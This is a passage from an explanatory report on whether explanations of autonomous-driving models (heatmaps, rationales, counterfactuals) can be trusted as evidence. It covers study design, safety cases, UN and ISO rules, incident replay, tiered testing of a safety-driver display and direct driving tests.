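In the ImageNet part of the study by Nguyen and colleagues, 161 people each judged 30 photographs in the main test, giving 4,830 answers. These were spread over five kinds of display and 450 photographs, so there were about two answers for each photograph and display. Suppose that people's true accuracy averages 80% and varies between photographs with a standard deviation of 20 points. The true variance is then 0.04, and having only two answers adds random variance of 0.06, so the reliability of the measured accuracy is 0.4. A true correlation of 0.35 between IoU and accuracy would then show up as 0.22, even if the IoU score were perfectly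 reliable. More answers per photograph might therefore raise the share of variation explained from 5% to about 12%, which is still small.

A narrow range of explanations can hide a much stronger relationship. Suppose the correlation between faithfulness and human performance is *r* across all heatmaps, from useless to excellent, and a study includes only established methods whose faithfulness varies *u* times as much. The expected correlation in that study is

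*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²).

With *r* = 0.6 and *u* = 0.3, *r*′ is 0.22. A researcher would see a weak correlation even though replacing a useless heatmap with an excellent one would help people a great deal.

Each cause predicts a different result if researchers change the study.

| Possible cause | Change to the study | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Different properties | Add a prediction task in which ordinary knowledge gives the wrong answer | Faithfulness correlates with predictions but not with ratings |
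| Poor measurement | Collect more answers per explanation and repeat the automatic test with other fills | The correlation rises as both results become more repeatable |
| Narrow range | Include explanations known to be right and others known to be wrong | A correlation appears across the wider range |

The existing evidence suggests mainly that automatic scores and human performance reflect different properties. A narrow range is unlikely to explain the results of PASTA, which covers many heatmap methods and several classifiers, or of *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, which deliberately varied correctness. Range probably matters more in Colin and colleagues' study. In its husky and wolf task, most of the real heatmaps were clearly more useful than the unrelated ones, but deletion scores could not rank the real ones by usefulness. A heatmap apparently needs some connection with the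 model to teach people about it, but beyond that, readability may matter more than further gains in faithfulness.

### A comparison for driving

These correlations may not hold for driving. People can predict much of what a car does from ordinary driving knowledge, but few have firm expectations about how two families of leaves differ. Safety drivers also have only seconds to respond, whereas participants in these studies could look at still images for longer.

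If automatic scores failed to identify the most useful heatmaps for simple classifiers, a developer needs evidence before assuming they will succeed for a planner. The husky result is more encouraging, because heatmaps helped people discover a shortcut in an unexpected part of the image. Heatmaps could also reveal a planner's shortcut based on brake lights, but not one based on the car's own speed, which isn't in the image.

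None of the driving experiments in the earlier sections scored a range of explanations for faithfulness and then tested people on the same ones. OCTET came close by planting a flaw in a classifier and asking people to predict its decisions, but it compared only one kind of explanation with none. A fuller study could work as follows:

1. Researchers train five driving models in a simulator to brake for different causes, such as pedestrians, brake lights or either. They confirm the causes by removing each object alone and in combination.
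2. They explain the same clips in six ways: two kinds of heatmap, a box around one object, a counterfactual image, a sentence naming the true cause, and a sentence that always names the pedestrian.
3. They score each explanation by removing the objects it identifies, again alone and in combination, and measuring the change in planned stopping distance.
4. Each participant studies explained clips from one model with one kind of explanation, then predicts whether the model will brake in 12 new clips without explanations. Half of these show a pedestrian without brake lights or the reverse.
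5. Other participants rate the same explanations for clarity and trust.

The sentence that always names the pedestrian is especially useful because the same wording is faithful for some of the models and false for others. Readability would therefore explain little of any difference in people's predictions.

The number of combinations of model and explanation matters as much as the number of participants. A study needs about 29 independent data points to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5, and five models with six explanations each give 30. With 30 people per combination, the study would need 900 participants, fewer than the 1,150 in Colin and colleagues' experiments. If individual scores vary as much as they did in OCTET, each combination's average score would have a standard error of about 3 points. Combinations that share a model are not fully independent, so adding models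 would be a better use of money than adding participants.

If people's predictions became more accurate as faithfulness rose but their ratings did not rise, developers could use the automatic score to screen explanations before testing them on safety drivers. If people predicted no better with the true sentence than with the false one, the next step would be to check whether they had read the sentence.

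## Using explanation tests as evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. It starts with a claim about the whole car and divides that claim into narrower ones until a test result, an analysis or a record can support each one. Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim or its evidence.

In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026), Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues built a safety case for SimLingo, a VLA that drives in the CARLA simulator and takes instructions from its user. Their top claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use. They divided this claim by listing five functions, such as rejecting dangerous instructions, and nine situations, such as changing lanes and reversing. They worked out what would happen in each situation if a function failed, and rated how severe,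 likely and controllable the hazard would be.

One of the five functions is to provide commentary based on the current driving scenario. Checking that the objects SimLingo mentions are present would support a claim about that function. It would not be evidence that SimLingo drives for the reasons it gives, although a hurried reviewer might think it was.

### Four claims and the tests that bear on them

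Developers can use explanations to support at least four claims, and each needs a different test.

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | Evidence that does not | Result that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model reacts to the right causes | Changes in the plan when testers remove or add objects, alone and in combination | Localisation scores, plausibility ratings, an AI judge's approval of the rationale | The car drives on when a pedestrian is the only reason to stop |
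| An engineer can find faults with the explanation | Engineers' success at finding planted faults, with and without it | Deletion scores, ratings of clarity | Engineers find just as many faults in the same time using ordinary logs |
| A passenger or safety driver will intervene when needed | Observed interventions, both when the car will fail and when it will cope | Trust questionnaires, faithfulness scores | People miss more failures than the safety case allows |
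| An investigator can reconstruct why the car acted | Investigators' findings on staged incidents whose causes they have not been told | Agreement between the rationale and the trajectory | Investigators blame the wrong cause, or a replay does not reproduce the action |

A tester can find out what the model reacts to without using an explanation. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale et al., 2026) applied seven kinds of disturbance, including fog, darkness and motion blur, to 1,996 recorded driving clips and measured how far a VLA's trajectory moved. Comparing the clean and disturbed clips showed that all seven had an effect. A causal graph fitted to the data, a more elaborate kind of explanation, linked only three of the seven disturbances to the trajectory. For a claim about what the model reacts to, an explanation is most useful for suggesting what to remove or disturb next.

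The evidence needed also depends on what the safety case claims. If it claims only that the car brakes for pedestrians, the developer doesn't have to show that the sentence on the screen influenced the braking. To claim that the car acts on its written reasons, the developer also has to edit the text and show that the trajectory responds to its meaning.

OCTET's planted fault is a good example to follow when testing claims about finding faults, but a test for a safety case should also include some models with no planted fault. Engineers who expect a fault may think they see one in every model, and an explanation that encouraged this would waste their time.

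Claims that explanations help people intervene need the most care because they can change how a developer treats a hazard. If drivers can reliably take over, the hazard counts as more controllable, and the developer may leave in place a fault it would otherwise have to fix. A study with a dozen drivers per group is too small to justify leaving the fault in place. An unfaithful explanation could still support the claim that drivers can take over if it worked well as a hazard warning. A passenger in a driverless taxi can't take over, so the developer could claim at most that she would ask the car to pull over.

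The evidence on whether investigators could trace an incident back to its cause is discouraging. Priyadershi and colleagues tested whether a learned classifier could identify the disturbance from signals downstream of it. It was right about 30% of the time, no better than always guessing the most common answer (30.8%). Human investigators with the full recording might do better, but the developer would have to show that they do.

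### What rules and standards ask for

In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules approved two regulations under separate treaties. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. UN Regulation No. 185 covers the approval of vehicles and is not yet in force. Under a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, it will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object. Each country decides how much of the other, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, to put into national law.

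Both drafts rely heavily on the safety case. Japan's representative told the forum in March that they depended more on safety management, safety cases and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session report in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. The law firm Sidley likewise found no quantitative performance requirements in the draft technical regulation. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives one example of what the user must be told, which is whether an attempt to switch the system on has worked, but this doesn't explain why the car brakes.

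According to GlobalAutoRegs, a September 2026 proposal from Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road-safety group would go a little further and have the car tell the user when it cancels a handover of control, and why. This reason should be easier to get right than a reason for braking, because the software can report the rule that triggered the cancellation.

ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI safety in road vehicles, deals with explanations more directly. Priyadershi and colleagues at NVIDIA report that it lists explainability as a safety-related property. It also describes how a triggering condition can lead through an AI error to hazardous behaviour, and requires developers to analyse the errors and faults involved. Like the other standards they studied, it describes the outcome and leaves the method to the developer.

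They therefore wrote 19 criteria of their own, based on ISO/PAS 8800, two other ISO standards and a guide to machine-learning safety called AMLAS. They gave each of six kinds of explanation 2 points for a criterion that its output could satisfy in principle, 1 for a partial match and 0 for a failure. For each stage of development, they then calculated

gap = (best causal method's score − best other method's score) / maximum score.

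The four criteria for identifying hazards are worth up to 8 points in total. A structural causal model, which draws arrows from causes to effects, scored 8, and the best of the other methods, counterfactual explanations, scored 3. A common kind of heatmap failed 14 of the 19 criteria overall, while a VLA's written reasoning failed seven and fully satisfied three. The written reasoning did as well as the causal methods on the criteria for monitoring a car in service, which require a timely warning that something is wrong. That fits the finding that trajectories that didn't match their text were more often unsafe.

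The basic argument is sound because even a perfect ranked list of important inputs does not show what causes what, so it cannot describe a chain of events. But the size of the gap depends on how Priyadershi and colleagues read the standards. They took "causal" strictly, to mean what would happen under an intervention, and they acknowledge that other readings would favour causal methods less. A causal model with the wrong causal links would also meet every criterion in full, so the criteria can show that an explanation is the wrong kind for a task but not that it is accurate.

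The other documents are no more specific about accuracy. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, as a non-prescriptive framework for evidence-based arguments on topics including transparency. IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard on transparency, comes closest to grading explanations. It sets levels for the information a system gives groups such as users and accident investigators, and the higher levels for users include explanations of why the system has just acted. The levels describe the kind of information provided and don't measure its faithfulness. The standard in the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is about driving and uses careful and competent human drivers as the benchmark.

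None of these rules and standards appears to set a minimum score for how faithful or useful an explanation must be. A single minimum would be hard to defend, because Florez-Zela found that deletion scores for one detector differed between two sets of roads. A regulator could more easily require developers to state which claim an explanation supports, which test they used and what result would have made them withdraw the claim.

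### Recording what happened and explaining why

The draft technical regulation requires cars to store safety-related data for analysing events, along with information from the manufacturer on how to interpret it. Proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would also require that authorities can retrieve the data through a publicly available standard interface and that the car can display when someone switched the system on or off.

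Such a record can settle important questions, including whether the person or the system was driving, but it does not establish why the system acted. In the earlier example of the pedestrian and the brake lights, a recorder could store the video, the car's speed, the moment of braking and the sentence on the screen. All of these would be the same whether the model had reacted to the pedestrian or to the lights, so the record would show that the car displayed the sentence but not whether the sentence gave the real reason for braking.

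To tell the two causes apart, an investigator would have to run the model again with the pedestrian or the lights removed. That requires the exact version of the model, its complete sensor input and the car's recent motion. For a model like Alpamayo-R1, it also requires the random numbers used to generate the original trajectory. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) recommends specifying testability requirements so that a finished system supports explanation and diagnosis. Being able to replay a decision exactly would be a sensible requirement for a driving model.

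Regulators have started to discuss this problem. In October 2026, Japan submitted a paper to the UN working group on end-to-end driving systems. The summary by GlobalAutoRegs lists concerns that the model's decisions are hard to inspect and reproduce, and that root causes are hard to find after accidents. Japan proposes to identify the main issues, discuss whether such systems need their own requirements, and only then amend the rules. The group has until January 2029 to deliver its draft proposals. The Netherlands has suggested regulating AI in vehicles through companies' management processes instead of technical requirements, which would make a mandatory test of explanations less likely.

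### Three tiers of testing for one display

A developer cannot run a track study every time an engineer changes the software. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose three tiers for evaluating AI systems that work with people. The first, which takes the fewest resources, tests the AI alone. The second uses surrogates, such as AI models that simulate human users, to try out designs quickly. The third uses real participants and is mainly for systems close to deployment. The proposal is about AI in general, but it suits explanations well.

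A developer building a display that shows safety drivers which object the planner is responding to, much as CW-Net's did, should run automatic tests on the first working version and again whenever the driving model changes. In these tests, software removes each object that the display names and checks whether the plan changes, then does the same for objects that the display leaves out. If removing the named objects often leaves the plan unchanged, there is no reason to show the display to a driver yet.

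Surrogates become useful when the designers are choosing between wordings and timings, and they can be very simple. At 14 m/s (about 50 km/h), a car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs 14²/(2 × 7) = 14 metres to stop. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to read a message and react travels another 21 metres first, for a total of 35 metres. If the message appears when the pedestrian is 30 metres away, a driver who waits for it will hit her, so the designers can reject that timing without recruiting participants.

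A design that passes still lacks evidence about real drivers. Kulveit and colleagues warn that language-model surrogates probably underrepresent fatigue, emotional states, cognitive biases and the diversity of real users. Fatigue is a serious gap here because a safety driver may have to react after hours without incident. Language models can also make predictions without using the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim's middle level of evaluation, which gives ordinary people a simplified task, would be a useful extra step before track tests.

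Before the safety case relies on safety drivers to take over, the developer should test real safety drivers on a closed track, in shifts of realistic length with some failures and many uneventful stretches. Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring how many errors people detect when they supervise an AI and how well they sustain their attention. The developer should repeat the study if the display changes or the car starts to fail in different situations. An improved planner alone may justify repeating it, since Kulveit and colleagues cite research in which a more accurate AI made a human-AI team perform worse because people found the AI harder to predict.

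If only engineers used the same display, the final tier would be a search for planted faults instead of a track study of takeovers. If passengers saw the display and the safety case made no claim about their behaviour, the safety case would not need the final tier, though the developer might still want to know whether people liked the display.

### Testing the driving instead

Some engineers would leave explanations out of the safety case. A car's behaviour is what hurts people, and a tester can measure it by putting a dummy on a crossing and seeing whether the car stops. An explanation is one more thing that may be wrong. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024) describes a similar proposal for "certified AI", which relies on specification, realisation and tests.

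Measures of driving can also indicate danger without explaining the model's reasons. The European Commission presented results from 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes in SHRP2, a large US study of people driving their own cars. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an area under the curve of 0.883. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, this measure would correctly identify the crash about 88% of the time.

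The main weakness of driving tests is that they cover only the situations their designers include. Suppose a model brakes for brake lights but ignores pedestrians, and in one of every 1,000 stops there is a pedestrian but no braking car ahead. A test of 1,000 randomly chosen stops has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of including no such scene, and the model would then get a perfect score. But a faithful heatmap of almost any of those stops would highlight the brake lights.

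Motional's test with the cyclist is the best real example of an explanation revealing a fault that a driving test would miss. The car stopped every time, but the CW-Net display exposed a fault in the planner. The engineers could also have found this fault by logging which system applied the brakes.

This reply shows that explanations can help engineers find faults, but not that engineers find more faults this way than with other methods. Gerstenecker and colleagues found several faults in PlanT 2.0 by moving and deleting objects, without using explanations. A fair comparison would give two teams of engineers the same number of hours, one to work from explanations and the other to design difficult scenes, then count the faults each team confirmed in driving tests.

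Explanations also tend to give stronger evidence that a fault is present than that it is absent. Suppose 10% of models have a certain fault. An engineer with an explanation notices it 65% of the time, as in OCTET's study, and wrongly reports it in 10% of sound models. If the engineer reports the fault, the probability that the model has it rises from 10% to 42%, which easily justifies a driving test to check. If the engineer finds nothing, the probability falls only to about 4%, which may be far too high for a fault that could kill someone. Asking more engineers to look at the same explanation would help less than it seems, because they will all miss a fault that the explanation leaves out.
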